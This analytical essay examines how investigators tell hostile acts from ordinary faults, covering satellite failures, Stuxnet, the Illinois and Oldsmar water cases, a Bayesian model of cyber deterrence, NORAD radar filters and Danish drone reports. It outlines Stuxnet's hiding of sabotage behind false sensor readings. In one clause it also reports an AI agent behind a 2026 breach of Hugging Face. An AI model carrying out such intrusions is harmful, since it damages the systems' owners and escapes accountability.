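According to the slides, satellites rarely go from full health to total failure in one step. Most lose a backup or some performance first, so the months before a failure deserve as much attention as the final minute. McKnight also warns investigators not to settle on a theory early and recommends giving the data to a qualified third party with no stake in the answer.

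### Bright light from the Soviet Union, 1975

On 18 October 1975, intense infrared light from the western Soviet Union reached a DSP satellite that was watching Soviet missile silos from above the Indian Ocean. Aviation Week (1975) reported this on 8 December under the headline "Anti-Satellite Laser Use Suspected". According to the passages quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Blinding Satellites* (2004), the magazine described five such incidents, in which the light was 10 to 1,000 times as intense as that from a missile launch or a forest fire. At least one lasted more than four hours. The sensors apparently suffered no permanent damage. On 17 and 18 November, the infrared sensors that two other Air Force satellites, on elongated orbits, used to find the horizon had similar trouble over the Soviet Union.

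Many people in the Defense Department first thought that the Soviet Union was experimenting with lasers. This was a reasonable suspicion, because blinding the warning satellites would be a sensible way to begin an attack. According to The Space Review, US analysts also believed that the Soviet Union probably had a high-power laser on the ground, possibly already in operation. But Donald Rumsfeld, the new defense secretary, played down the laser reports at his first meeting with the press. Pentagon background material soon afterwards attributed the light to breaks in Soviet gas pipelines.

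Four hours of light fits a burning pipeline better than a laser test, which has little reason to last so long. The location also counts slightly against a laser, because the light was reported in the western Soviet Union, while the Soviet laser site that later worried the Pentagon was at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. However, the light's position may have been less certain than the reports implied. The satellite, F-2, was more than four years old and had been designed to last 15 months. One of the star sensors it used to determine where it was pointing had failed, and the backup was working only intermittently.

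Measuring the light's spectrum, or checking whether another satellite also detected it, could have distinguished a fire from a laser. A laser emits at one narrow wavelength, while burning gas gives off infrared light over broad bands. A laser beam that spreads by 1 centimetre per kilometre is only about 360 metres wide when it reaches a satellite 36,000 km away. Any other satellite with a view of the same spot would therefore have detected a fire, but almost certainly not a laser aimed at its neighbour. The November incidents might provide this kind of evidence if the horizon sensors were reacting to fires that were also visible to F-2, but nobody seems to have published a comparison.

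In the Arms Control Wonk post, Jeffrey Lewis accepts the pipeline explanation and adds that sensors built to detect faint heat are easy to dazzle. That is right, but part of his argument is circular. He says the gas fires were 10 to 1,000 times brighter than a missile launch, but those figures are for the unexplained light. He cites no pipeline breaks whose dates and places matched the incidents, which would be better support.

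The gas-fire explanation seems to have become firmer with repetition. The Space Review says only that the Pentagon thought gas fires might have blinded the satellites. In 1984, The Christian Science Monitor's *US laser mirrors to Moscow* reported that an unusually large pipeline fire was widely believed to be responsible. It added that officials blamed later blindings, including one in late 1982, on reflected sunlight, which very probably also caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Fires remain the most likely cause of the 1975 blindings, mainly because of how long the blindings lasted, but the public evidence is thin for such a widely held explanation.

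On 14 December 1975, six days after the Aviation Week story, the Air Force launched another DSP satellite, F-5. Within four days it was tumbling out of control. Its telemetry suggested that a faulty heater had let fuel freeze and thaw in a pipe until a valve burst and the escaping fuel set the satellite spinning. The investigators could not narrow the failure to one cause, though a heater in the fuel system of an older sister satellite later malfunctioned. Without the telemetry, an analyst who thought a Soviet laser had blinded F-2 could easily have blamed the Soviet Union for the loss of F-5 as well.

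The United States prepared for lasers anyway. The Air Force modified some DSP sensors to make them harder to blind. In 1976 President Ford, worried about Soviet anti-satellite weapons, approved the policy in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 333*. A passage from it quoted by the Harvard Kennedy School lists "possible laser attacks" among the threats that satellites should survive. These precautions made sense even if fires had caused every incident, because losing missile warning would be far worse than taking unnecessary precautions.

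The CIA also sought direct evidence of the lasers. In 1977 it installed a telescope on a mountain in Iran to detect and measure lasers from Sary Shagan when they were pointed at satellites in low orbit. The Space Review reports that the CIA had to abandon the telescope before it became operational. In 1985 a senior Soviet defence official admitted that his country tested lasers against orbiting satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Laser Tests Held in Space, Soviets Admit for 1st Time* (1985). The admission shows that the Pentagon's general worry was justified, but it barely changes the odds of a laser attack in October 1975 because it doesn't establish when the tests began or whether they reached satellites as high as F-2.

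### Did hackers destroy ROSAT?

In 1998 ROSAT, a US-German X-ray telescope, turned towards the Sun, and the sunlight permanently damaged its sensor. Some accounts blame hackers who had broken into computers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland.

The usual explanation is a series of equipment problems rather than hacking. ROSAT was eight years old, and a star tracker on its main telescope had failed earlier that year. Its controllers were using a substitute, which made the satellite harder to steer. During a turn in September, one of the spinning wheels that rotated the satellite reached its maximum speed, and the controllers could not stop the telescope from swinging across the Sun. This fits the pattern McKnight's slides describe, in which losing one part leaves a satellite vulnerable to the next problem.

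The hacking account does not explain how an intruder at Goddard could have affected ROSAT. The satellite's controllers worked at the German Space Operations Center in Bavaria, so the intruder would have needed to reach the German command system or alter something that the Germans then sent to the satellite. An intrusion at about the right time is weak evidence that this happened. If intruders were active in Goddard's networks on half the days of 1998, an ordinary fault had a 50% chance of falling on one of those days. The coincidence would then at most double the odds of an attack.

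The command log and the telemetry from the last turn would be much better evidence. If the wheel sped up as engineers would expect after a normal command, there would be almost no case for hacking. A command in the satellite's memory that was missing from the controllers' log would make an attack very likely. Without such a discrepancy, the satellite's age and failed star tracker are a sufficient explanation.

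### How a doubtful case becomes a statistic

Researchers who compile lists of cyber attacks in space have to decide what to do with cases like this. Ear, Remy and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Cyber Attacks against Space Systems with Missing Data*, took 72 attacks from four public collections of incidents. The larger version, Ear, Castanon Remy and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Cyber Attacks against Space Infrastructures with Missing Data*, has 108. Most descriptions came from the press and left out how the attackers got in or what they did next, so Ear and colleagues filled the gaps in three steps:

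1. They identify what the attacker achieved, such as stealing secrets. If the source doesn't say, they choose the most plausible aim.
2. They list the main stages the attacker must have passed through to get there.
3. They add the supporting activity each stage would have required. If an intruder controlled an internal server for months, for example, they assume that the intruder first explored the network.

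Several sequences usually fit one attack, and the 108 attacks produced 6,206 of them, or about 57 each. Ear and colleagues call the sequences "hypothetical but plausible" and say there are so many because the details are uncertain. Generating these sequences is a reasonable way to think about which defences might have helped. But the procedure starts after someone has decided that an attack took place, so a detailed sequence for a doubtful case is not evidence of an attack. Readers could also mistake the 6,206 sequences for real events.

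Both papers mention ROSAT in their introductions as an example, though it may not be an entry in the dataset. Both call a cyber attack's role in the failure "debatable", but then say the attack on Goddard shows that cyber attacks can physically damage space systems, which follows only if the attack caused the failure. Ear and colleagues wrote of "the cyber attack" at Goddard in 2023, and the 2025 paper calls it "the confirmed cyber attack". A break-in at Goddard may well be confirmed, but using the word alongside the damage to ROSAT also makes the disputed link between the two look stronger.

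When attacks are rare, a few doubtful entries in a failure record can greatly change the estimated base rate. Suppose a record of 2,000 satellite failures contains no confirmed cyber attacks but five disputed cases, each with a 5% probability of being one. The expected number of attacks is 0.25, so the base rate is 1 in 8,000. If a compiler enters all five as attacks, the base rate becomes 1 in 400. If another satellite then fails, and the evidence is 20 times as probable if the cause was an attack as if it was not, the probability of an attack is about 0.25% at the lower base rate and 4.8% at the higher one. The higher figure may be enough for the next compiler to list the failure as a "possible" attack, which would raise the base rate again.

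Leaving out every doubtful case would undercount attacks. It would be better to keep each case with a link to the original investigation and an estimated probability that it was an attack, so that 20 cases at 5% add up to one attack. The 108 attacks can't show what share of satellite failures are hostile without a count of all failures, and many of the attacks never damaged a satellite. Ear and colleagues found that protecting the links between satellites and their users could have stopped nearly half of the attacks.

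### Why failures stay secret

Records of satellite failures are scattered across several private and public databases. Integrity Applications lists six, the largest of which, from the insurer XL Catlin, has 390 entries. The smallest, McKnight's list of debris events, has 19. The databases conflict on basic facts such as launch dates. One satellite appears under four names, including Palapa 1C and Anatolia, so anyone who merged the lists carelessly could count one failure four times. The entries also rarely give symptoms in the order they occurred, which is the information an investigator needs first.

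The number of reported anomalies depends partly on how much attention people are paying. McKnight cites a study of the Space Shuttle in which anomaly reports jumped after the Challenger and Columbia disasters, then fell as successful flights followed. Some of the decline came from a real drop in anomalies, but people had also stopped thinking near misses were worth reporting.

Operators have good reasons not to disclose failures. McKnight points out in *Spacecraft Anomalies and Failures (SCAF) Workshop(s)* that companies protect proprietary designs, and military and intelligence agencies protect information about what their satellites can do. A full account of a failure could also worry customers or show an attacker what worked. The US workshops partly address this by spending one day on unclassified cases and another on classified ones, but commercial operators without clearances can't attend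 the second day.

Secrecy makes ordinary faults look stranger than they are. Suppose a part fails in 3% of the satellites that use it. An operator with ten such satellites has a 74% chance of seeing no failures, in which case a later failure will seem unprecedented. Ten such operators who shared their records would expect three failures among their 100 satellites and might identify the faulty part at once.

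*Satellite Anomalies* (Galvan, Hemenway and colleagues, 2014), a study for the RAND Corporation, proposed a central database of anomalies run by a steward that operators trust. Insurers already hold much of the data. They could reward clients who agree to share it, or publish anonymous totals themselves. Totals would help establish base rates but would be less useful for diagnosing a failure, which depends on the details that operators most want to hide. The *Summary of Stakeholder Inputs on Development of a Satellite Anomaly Database* (2018) reports that participants at a European space weather meeting suggested starting with failures that are already public, to show that a database is worth having. That would be easy, but public failures are probably not typical.

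The US government has long kept a database of this type, with contributions from seven countries, which researchers use to look for patterns by season, time of day and manufacturer. As its title, *Satellite Anomalies Due to Environment*, indicates, it covers only failures caused by the environment. Ear and colleagues' list covers attacks, for which they had found no single dataset as late as 2025. An analyst with an unexplained failure needs both kinds of case in one place, along with the many still marked "unknown", and no public database in 2026 seems to offer that.

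Better instruments on satellites would reduce the need to guess. An accelerometer can register an impact, and a light sensor can record a laser's wavelength and direction. The Pentagon has run experiments in orbit to detect laser attacks, according to Laser Focus World's *Pentagon seeks to detect laser attacks on satellites*. Such sensors are worth including because lasers and microwave weapons may leave little trace, as The Aerospace Corporation notes in its catalogue of attack methods. McKnight fears that small satellites are increasingly packed with so much equipment that they have no room for diagnostics.

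Investigators now rely more on software. The German Space Operations Center uses a system called ATHMoS to search telemetry for unusual behaviour, because no human could read 80,000 parameters. Other tools use flow charts to help analysts decide quickly whether charged particles could explain an anomaly, and developers are connecting these tools to programs that look for signs of jamming or intrusion. The combination should make investigators less likely to overlook a hypothesis. But the software still learns mostly from past cases, and if investigators labelled those wrongly, it will repeat their mistakes.

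John Klein, a space strategist, argues in SpaceNews that governments should also prepare for the accusation that might follow. He wants forensic data from satellites, ground stations and networks, with a record of everyone who has handled it, so that it could stand up in court. He also wants governments to involve intelligence agencies, allies and commercial operators, and commanders to practice attribution in war games. Commercial data would be especially valuable because an operator in another country can check it against its own satellites. This would require companies to release records of their failures before anyone knew whether an enemy was to blame.

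## Industrial control systems: Stuxnet, Illinois and Oldsmar

Failures in factories and waterworks are often no easier to attribute than satellite failures, even though engineers can take apart a broken pump and can almost never examine a failed satellite. Industrial control systems (computers that read sensors, open valves and set motor speeds) run the machinery at these sites. Iranian engineers had hundreds of broken centrifuges to examine and still seem to have missed a cyber attack, while American officials twice reported attacks on water supplies that the FBI could not confirm.

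### False readings at Natanz

At Natanz, Iran enriches uranium by feeding it as a gas into centrifuges, whose metal rotors spin about 63,000 times a minute. In the late 2000s the plant ran them in groups of 164, called cascades. Stuxnet, a malicious program, took over the centrifuges' controllers. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two versions that damaged the rotors in different ways.

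The earlier version of Stuxnet raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then replayed them in a loop while the pressure rose. The operators' screens and the alarm software received the recording.

The later version, from 2009, changed the rotors' speed. It ran them about a third too fast for 15 minutes, and about a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. Langner found that this version hid the changes by suspending the controller's normal program, a cruder method than the replay of recorded readings described in many retellings. With the program suspended, the speed values in the controller's memory stopped updating. Any screen that read from that memory would have kept showing the old speed, which looked right because the speed was supposed to be constant.

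Readings that an attacker controls look normal whether or not there is an attack, so the normal readings on the screens should not have changed an engineer's estimate of the chance of sabotage. An engineer who trusted the screens would have taken those readings as strong evidence against it. The silent alarms added no evidence, because they depended on the same false data.

A speed sensor wired separately from the controller would have been independent evidence, as would the noise in the hall. Langner thinks staff could have heard 164 rotors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protectors.

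### Why the damage looked like bad workmanship

Iran's engineers were used to centrifuges breaking. Their model, the IR-1, was an obsolete European design that they had never managed to run reliably. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects the plant, as saying that up to 10% of the centrifuges failed each year. Iran made replacements faster than the machines broke, and it had built a protection system that isolated a failing centrifuge while the others kept running. An isolated centrifuge appeared on the control-room screen as a grey dot among green ones. Grey dots are visible even in official photographs of the Iranian president's visit in 2008.

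The attackers seem to have taken advantage of this. The earlier version could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Langner argues that the attackers avoided doing so because Iranian engineers would soon have found the cause. Instead, it strained the rotors so that they broke early, often long after the attack had ended. An engineer who checked what the controller was doing when a rotor failed might therefore have found nothing wrong.

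During the Stuxnet attack, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, poor engineering or sabotage by their own people, according to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020). These suspicions were sensible. A faulty part could also have been a hostile act, since a foreign intelligence service had reportedly tampered with power units that Iran bought in Turkey.

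The number of failures should have counted against ordinary wear, though. About 5,900 centrifuges were spinning in November 2009, and at the normal failure rate of 10% a year, about 150 would break in three months. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 in late 2009 or early 2010. If those all broke within three months, the failure rate was nearly seven times normal.

A bad batch of parts could also have caused a cluster of failures. Albright and colleagues find this explanation awkward because the worst-affected section of the plant had worked well in early 2009, and bad parts would not explain why that section took so long to fail. The objection has some merit, but a rotor flaw may cause trouble only after months of use.

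### How outsiders found the code

The code was discovered through infected computers elsewhere, not through the broken centrifuges. Someone had submitted the earlier version to a shared virus-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. The 2009 version was easier to notice because it copied itself across networks and USB sticks, exploited previously unknown flaws in Windows and carried stolen digital certificates. In 2010 VirusBlokAda, a little-known antivirus company in Belarus, found it and alerted the rest of the industry.

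Researchers then worked out the target from frequencies in the code. The code treated 1,064 hertz as the motors' normal frequency, and a government official had given the same figure for the IR-1 centrifuge in 2008, long before outsiders knew of Stuxnet. Another frequency, 1,410 hertz, would spin an IR-1 rotor close to the speed at which it breaks apart. A malfunction could not have put these numbers in the code. However, Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the two makes of power-control unit that the code searched for.

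How much damage the code did is less certain. The figure of 1,000 centrifuges is inferred from IAEA reports, which recorded the number of cascades but not of broken rotors. In January 2010, 11 cascades with 1,804 centrifuges were disconnected in one section of the plant, and Iran may have removed some of those machines intact. It may also have quickly replaced broken centrifuges elsewhere, so the total could be higher. President Ahmadinejad admitted only to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges.

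Estimates for a single attack are also uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5* calculates that the earlier version could have destroyed up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade, but nobody has published a count of how many it did destroy. Langner points out that nobody outside knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had another cause. A reasonable estimate is that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, but the share that Stuxnet destroyed is much less certain. Dawn reports that the institute stood by its figure in February 2011, while noting that Iran had continued to stockpile enriched uranium.

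Once the code was public, Stuxnet became an obvious possible cause of anything that went wrong at Natanz. When enrichment stopped there in November 2010, Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, asked in their title whether the virus was responsible. It may have been, but Iran could also have stopped the machines to clean its computers.

### A login from Russia

The publicity also affected how people in the United States judged faults in their own equipment. On 10 November 2011 an Illinois intelligence centre issued a short report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". According to CIO, the centre was one of 72 locally run "fusion centers" that collect reports of possible security threats from utilities and others. A pump had failed at a water district in Springfield, and the computer logs recorded an earlier connection to the control system from a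 Russian internet address. The centre concluded that hackers had stolen passwords from the company that supplied the system.

Joe Weiss, a control-system security specialist, read parts of the report to a journalist. The resulting story, The Christian Science Monitor's *Cyberattack on Illinois water utility may confirm Stuxnet warnings*, also quoted a Homeland Security spokesman, who said there was "no credible corroborated data" of a risk to critical infrastructure.

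The person who had logged in was Jim Mimlitz, an American contractor who worked on the system. The Associated Press (2011) reported that he had connected while on holiday in Russia, five months before the pump failed. Investigators had assumed that someone stole his password, so they evidently knew the account was his, but nobody phoned him. He said he could have cleared the matter up quickly.

Even without the call, the login was weak evidence. Suppose authorized users connected to this system from abroad once a year on average. About 34% of ordinary pump failures would then follow such a login within five months. If every act of sabotage did too, the likelihood ratio would be only about 3. If sabotage caused one pump failure in 10,000, the login would raise the probability of sabotage from 0.01% to 0.03%. A foreign login a minute before the failure would have been far more suspicious, because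 few ordinary failures would come so soon after an innocent login.

The FBI and Homeland Security found no evidence of an intrusion, stolen passwords or unauthorised traffic from Russia, according to the official statement quoted by Krebs on Security. Many utilities keep records too poor for such a finding to mean much, but a senior official said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs?* that these logs were detailed enough to rule out an intrusion. The logs and Mimlitz's account of his holiday leave little doubt that none took place.

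Homeland Security publicly blamed the fusion center for the false report. But according to Reason's *DHS Spread False Report of Hacking of Water Pump*, a Senate subcommittee found that the department's own intelligence office had repeated the claim to Congress and the intelligence agencies five days after the center's report. Anyone who received both reports could easily have taken the second as confirmation of the first.

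### Oldsmar: an intruder or an employee?

On 5 February 2021 an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, reported that someone had raised the setting for sodium hydroxide from about 100 parts per million to 11,100. Treatment plants add a little of this chemical to control acidity, but it is also the main ingredient of liquid drain cleaner. The operator restored the setting within minutes.

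Three days later Bob Gualtieri, the county sheriff, held a news conference about what he called an "awful intrusion", Good Morning America reported. Investigators said a hacker had used remote access software. Later that month the mayor told the city council, "We were breached, there's no question", according to ProPublica. Federal agencies warned other waterworks to improve their security.

The public was not in danger, because the treated water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the supply. Al Braithwaite, then the city manager, said in ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021) that acidity alarms would also have alerted staff in time. The evidence for a hacker was the operator's report and some computer logs that officials mentioned. Snopes' *Was a Florida Water Treatment Plant Hacked?* noted at the time that no outside security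 auditor had corroborated the claims.

In March 2023 Braithwaite, who had since left the job, told a conference that the affair was a "non-event" that was over in two minutes. He said an employee had clicked the wrong buttons and then alerted his superiors, according to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023). WUSF (2023) reports that people had called the same employee a hero for catching the change.

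The FBI was more guarded, telling CyberScoop that it "was not able to confirm" that a targeted cyber intrusion had started the incident. Some news reports went further, including ABC Action News' *FBI and former city manager say Oldsmar cyberattack never happened*, which reports the FBI as saying that an employee was the likely cause. The bureau's statement to CyberScoop doesn't identify a cause.

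The better the plant's records were, the more the FBI's failure to confirm an intrusion suggests there wasn't one. Likewise, the lack of evidence in the Havana cases mattered only to the extent that the search was thorough. Nobody seems to have published the plant's logs, so outsiders can't tell how good they were.

Braithwaite is a useful witness because he dealt with the investigation as city manager. But he had described the incident as a real break-in in 2021, and a mistake by one employee is less embarrassing for a city. If the old setting was 100, typing 11 in front of it would produce 11,100, which looks like a typing slip, but an intruder could have entered the same number. A mistake now seems more likely than an attack, but no published evidence shows that the employee made the change or that nobody connected from outside.

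### What each kind of evidence was worth

| Evidence | Natanz | Illinois | Oldsmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign address | Played no part in the discovery | A Russian address in the log | None made public |
| Physical fault | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced | One failed pump | None |
| Recovered code | Yes, with settings that matched the centrifuges | None | None made public |
| Someone to ask | Engineers whom false readings had misled | The contractor who had logged in | The operator, who may have made the change |

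Recovered code was by far the best evidence of a hostile act, because wear, weather and mistakes do not produce software designed to break a particular machine. The physical faults at Natanz and in Illinois were poor evidence, since centrifuges and pumps also break in normal use. At Natanz, engineers learned more from the number of failures than they could have from any single broken rotor.

Asking the contractor would have taken little effort and would have settled the Illinois case, partly because investigators could check his answer against the logs and his travel. The Oldsmar operator was harder to rely on because he was both the main witness to the change and a possible cause of it. His report therefore could not serve as independent evidence that someone else was responsible.

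A foreign address is weak evidence of who is responsible, even when an attack is real. In 1998 the United States traced intrusions into military computers to Abu Dhabi while it was preparing for possible action against Iraq. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel, as Baliga and colleagues recount. Malicious code is good evidence of an attack but weaker evidence of who carried it out, because an attacker can borrow another country's tools.

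### Deterrence when blame is uncertain

Baliga and colleagues ask how such errors affect the decision to attack. Their model has one defender and n possible attackers. With probability γ, one attacker, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender doesn't see this decision, only a signal, s, which represents everything she knows about the event, such as the address, the style of the code and the choice of target. She then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

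One of the possible signals is "business as usual", which the model calls the null signal. It allows for three kinds of error:

- In a false alarm, the defender sees signs of an attack when there was none, as in Illinois.
- In a detection failure, there was an attack but everything looks normal. Baliga and colleagues give Stuxnet as their example.
- In a misidentification, the attack was real but the defender blames the wrong attacker, as the United States did in 1998.

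The defender works out each attacker's guilt by Bayes' rule. Let pᵢ be the probability that attacker i uses an opportunity, πᵢ(s) the probability of the signal if i attacked, and π₀(s) its probability if nobody did. Then:

P(i guilty | s) = γ pᵢ πᵢ(s) / [n π₀(s) + γ Σⱼ pⱼ (πⱼ(s) − π₀(s))]

The defender gains y from retaliating against the guilty party and y − 1 from retaliating against an innocent one. She therefore retaliates when the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. The payoffs set this threshold, as they do for any other response. An attacker weighs what he gains from attacking against how much the attack raises his chance of facing retaliation.

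The formula shows why one state's aggression can embolden another. Suppose that states A and B leave identical traces, that there are no false alarms, and that the defender retaliates only when she is at least 70% sure who attacked. If A attacks at 10% of its opportunities and B at 30%, there is a 75% chance that B is behind any given attack, so she retaliates against B. If A then raises its rate to 20%, the probability that B is guilty falls to 60%, and B can attack without retaliation although B itself has not changed. B will then attack more often, until its higher attack rate makes it a stronger suspect again.

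This gives attackers a reason to imitate a state with a bad reputation. American authorities say that Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, attackers most often imitate aggressive states and states whose attacks are usually easy to identify. A government that prepares to deter only its one or two worst enemies may therefore encourage its other enemies to attack.

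### When better detection weakens deterrence

A defender with better information usually deters more attacks. In the model, reducing false alarms always helps, because the remaining alarms are more credible and the defender is readier to act on them. A check such as telephoning Mimlitz, which nobody did, would therefore help deter real attackers as well as prevent embarrassment. Detecting more attacks also helps when the newly detected ones point clearly to the right attacker.

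But Baliga and colleagues found two exceptions. In the first, the defender detects more attacks but can't tell who carried them out. Their invented example has Iran facing Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliating only when it is more than 75% sure:

1. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. One of its signals can come only from a Saudi attack, so Iran retaliates whenever it sees that signal, and this deters some Saudi attacks.
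2. Iran then improves its sensors and misses no Israeli attacks, but the newly detected ones produce the "Saudi" signal. Iran can no longer trust that signal and stops retaliating after it.
3. Saudi Arabia now attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks have always looked Israeli, so Iran becomes less sure about the "Israeli" signal too.
4. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and both countries attack whenever they can.

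In the second exception, a clue that proves guilt when present makes the defender doubt other attacks that lack it. Suppose three-quarters of one country's attacks produce a suspicious signal, false alarms produce the same signal a quarter of the time when nobody attacks, and the defender needs to be 50% sure before she retaliates. If the country attacks at a quarter of its opportunities, the signal makes her exactly 50% sure, which is just enough for her to retaliate some of the time.

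She then learns that she can find a unique piece of code in a quarter of this country's attacks. When she finds it, she always retaliates. But when she sees a suspicious signal without the code, she is now only 40% sure that the country attacked, because a real attack might well have contained it. The country can exploit her doubt, so in the model's equilibrium it attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter, even though she can now identify some of its attacks with certainty.

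This result depends on the attacker knowing what the defender can detect. A defender who improves her sensors in secret can only gain. Stuxnet's developers appear to have known a great deal about what the operators at Natanz could see, so the assumption of an informed attacker is plausible.

### What the model assumes about retaliation

The defender in the model knows how often each rival attacks and how often each signal occurs, updates her beliefs correctly, and never gains by punishing someone innocent. She is always willing to retaliate once she is sure enough, because Baliga and colleagues deliberately set aside the older question of whether a threat to retaliate is credible.

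A real leader may gain at home from punishing an unpopular country whether or not it is guilty, or may fear escalation too much to retaliate even when the evidence is good. The model also ends before the punished country can strike back. The probabilities are a bigger problem, because Iran could not have estimated how often a cyber attack would look like bad workmanship. Langner says that nobody at the time imagined an attack like Stuxnet. The model also assumes that an attacker cares about retaliation, which is doubtful for a teenager who expects no one to find him and more so for an AI agent, like those behind the 2026 breach of Hugging Face.

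The model is therefore more useful for showing how incentives can work than for predicting how often states will attack. Its main policy advice depends less on the exact numbers. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), by the same three researchers, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, recommends retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't. One of their examples from 2020 shows why a government might commit itself to this in advance. Without a commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either an ambiguous or a clear signal, but with one, she retaliates 75% of the time after the clear signal and never after the ambiguous one.

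*Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) presents a later model in which the defender can advertise her ability to retaliate, though the attacker can't check the claim. In some equilibria, this deters attacks. But even a demonstrated ability to retaliate would not have helped Iran in 2009, when its engineers were still looking for faulty parts.

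## Unidentified objects and navigation faults in the air, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023, after a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed North America, NORAD changed its radar settings, which had been filtering out objects of that kind. Within days, fighters shot down three more objects, over Alaska, Canada's Yukon territory and Lake Huron. Nobody has publicly shown that any of the three was hostile.

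### What a velocity filter removes

A radar can use the shift in an echo's frequency to measure how fast an object is approaching or receding. Birds, clouds and other slow things return so many echoes that software discards anything below a chosen speed. General Glen VanHerck, NORAD's commander, called this setting a "velocity gate" when explaining the new detections to reporters, according to DefenseScoop. Other filters work by size and altitude, according to FlightGlobal. A balloon drifts with the wind and may reflect very little, so it can fall below the limits. Lieutenant-General Pelletier told Canadian members of parliament that NORAD reviewed its data after the Chinese balloon incident and lowered the limits for speed and for radar cross-section (how strongly an object reflects the pulse), according to testimony published by openparliament.ca.

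To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 harmless slow objects for every spy balloon, and the old filter lets through 10% of the spy balloons and 0.1% of the harmless objects. An object on the screen then has about a 9% chance of being a spy balloon. If a looser filter lets through 90% of the spy balloons and 20% of the harmless objects, NORAD would find nine times as many spy balloons, but each object on the screen would have less than a 0.5% chance of being one. The screens would show about 180 times as many objects, even though the objects in the sky were the same as before.

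In Government Executive (2023), VanHerck gave a second reason for the detections, a "heightened alert" that had people looking harder. He also said it was hard for fighter pilots to factually describe something they were flying past so quickly.

The Pentagon justified shooting down the object off Alaska by the danger it posed to civilian aircraft at 40,000 feet. A research balloon at that altitude would also endanger aircraft, so NORAD didn't need to know who owned the object before shooting it down. The Pentagon's announcement didn't give the object's origin or purpose.

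On 16 February President Biden said that improved radar helped explain the detections (Glesby, 2023). He also said the intelligence agencies thought the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. The most specific candidate was a small foil balloon launched by a hobby club in Illinois. The club had lost contact with it near Alaska, and forecast winds would have carried it over the Yukon on the day a fighter shot down an object there. The time and place suggest the object may have been this balloon, but the Yukon search ended within a week without finding wreckage. The balloon also can't explain the object off Alaska, which was about the size of a small car.

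### Copenhagen, 22 September 2025

In Denmark two and a half years later, most of the reports came from people rather than instruments. On the evening of 22 September 2025, an employee at Copenhagen Airport reported two large drones, and within minutes the authorities closed the airspace to everything except emergency landings. The next day police described two or three large drones flown by "a capable actor", according to AccessWDUN's *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours* (2025). Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called it the most serious attack so far on Denmark's critical infrastructure.

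The employee had never seen a real drone. She described one object as about 1.5 metres square with a propeller at each corner, like a robotic lawnmower, and the other as smaller, white and faster. Police interviewed her four times and had experts analyse a colleague's phone video, according to sUAS News' *The Drone That Wasn’t* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Danish outlet Frihedsbrevet. They concluded that the large light was a training plane from Roskilde and the small zigzagging one was a reflection inside the camera lens. DroneXL (2025) reports that the flight school had confirmed within three days of the closure that its plane was in the area. When the employee watched the video again, she agreed that it could easily show a small aircraft.

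The response also produced a new sighting. Police sent up a helicopter to look for the drones, and another employee took it for a drone. (Swedish patrol boats may have had a similar effect when they frightened herring near the navy's hydrophones.)

According to The Straits Times' *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026), the police closed the case in June 2026, after nine months, with no suspects. Chief Inspector Søren Thomassen said they could neither confirm drone activity nor rule it out. In Omni's *Danska drönarlarm varken bekräftade eller avfärdade* (2026), he says that witness statements and isolated radar echoes still point to activity the police can't explain. The training plane explains the video but not necessarily the echoes, which are weak evidence of a drone because birds and weather also produce them.

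Thomassen admitted that in 2025 the police had not been clear enough about their reservations, according to Swissinfo's *La Policía no halla pruebas de que drones provocaran cierre del aeropuerto* (2026). Closing the airspace was reasonable even if a drone was fairly unlikely, because a collision could kill hundreds of people. But describing the pilot as capable required much better evidence that a pilot existed.

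Investigations elsewhere in Denmark also failed to confirm illegal drones. After people reported drones near the airports at Esbjerg, Sønderborg and Skrydstrup on 24 September, police interviewed witnesses and studied video but found no proof of illegal drone flights that threatened security, according to B.T.'s *Politi efter mulige dronehændelser* (2026). That wording does not rule out hobbyist flights. The broadcaster TV 2 then asked all 12 police districts for their results. None of the eight that had reached a conclusion could say with certainty that there had been illegal drones, according to B.T.'s *Medie* (2026). Nationwide, police had received more than 7,000 reports and confirmed none of them.

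### Two hundred reports from Danish bases

The armed forces concluded that several of the almost 200 reports from military units between 22 September and 6 October 2025 were of real drones. Their evaluation, Forsvarskommandoen's *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), bases this on soldiers' observations and technical information. At one air station, thermal equipment confirmed what people had seen. The crew of a military vessel, also using a thermal sensor, reported that four drones had surrounded it.

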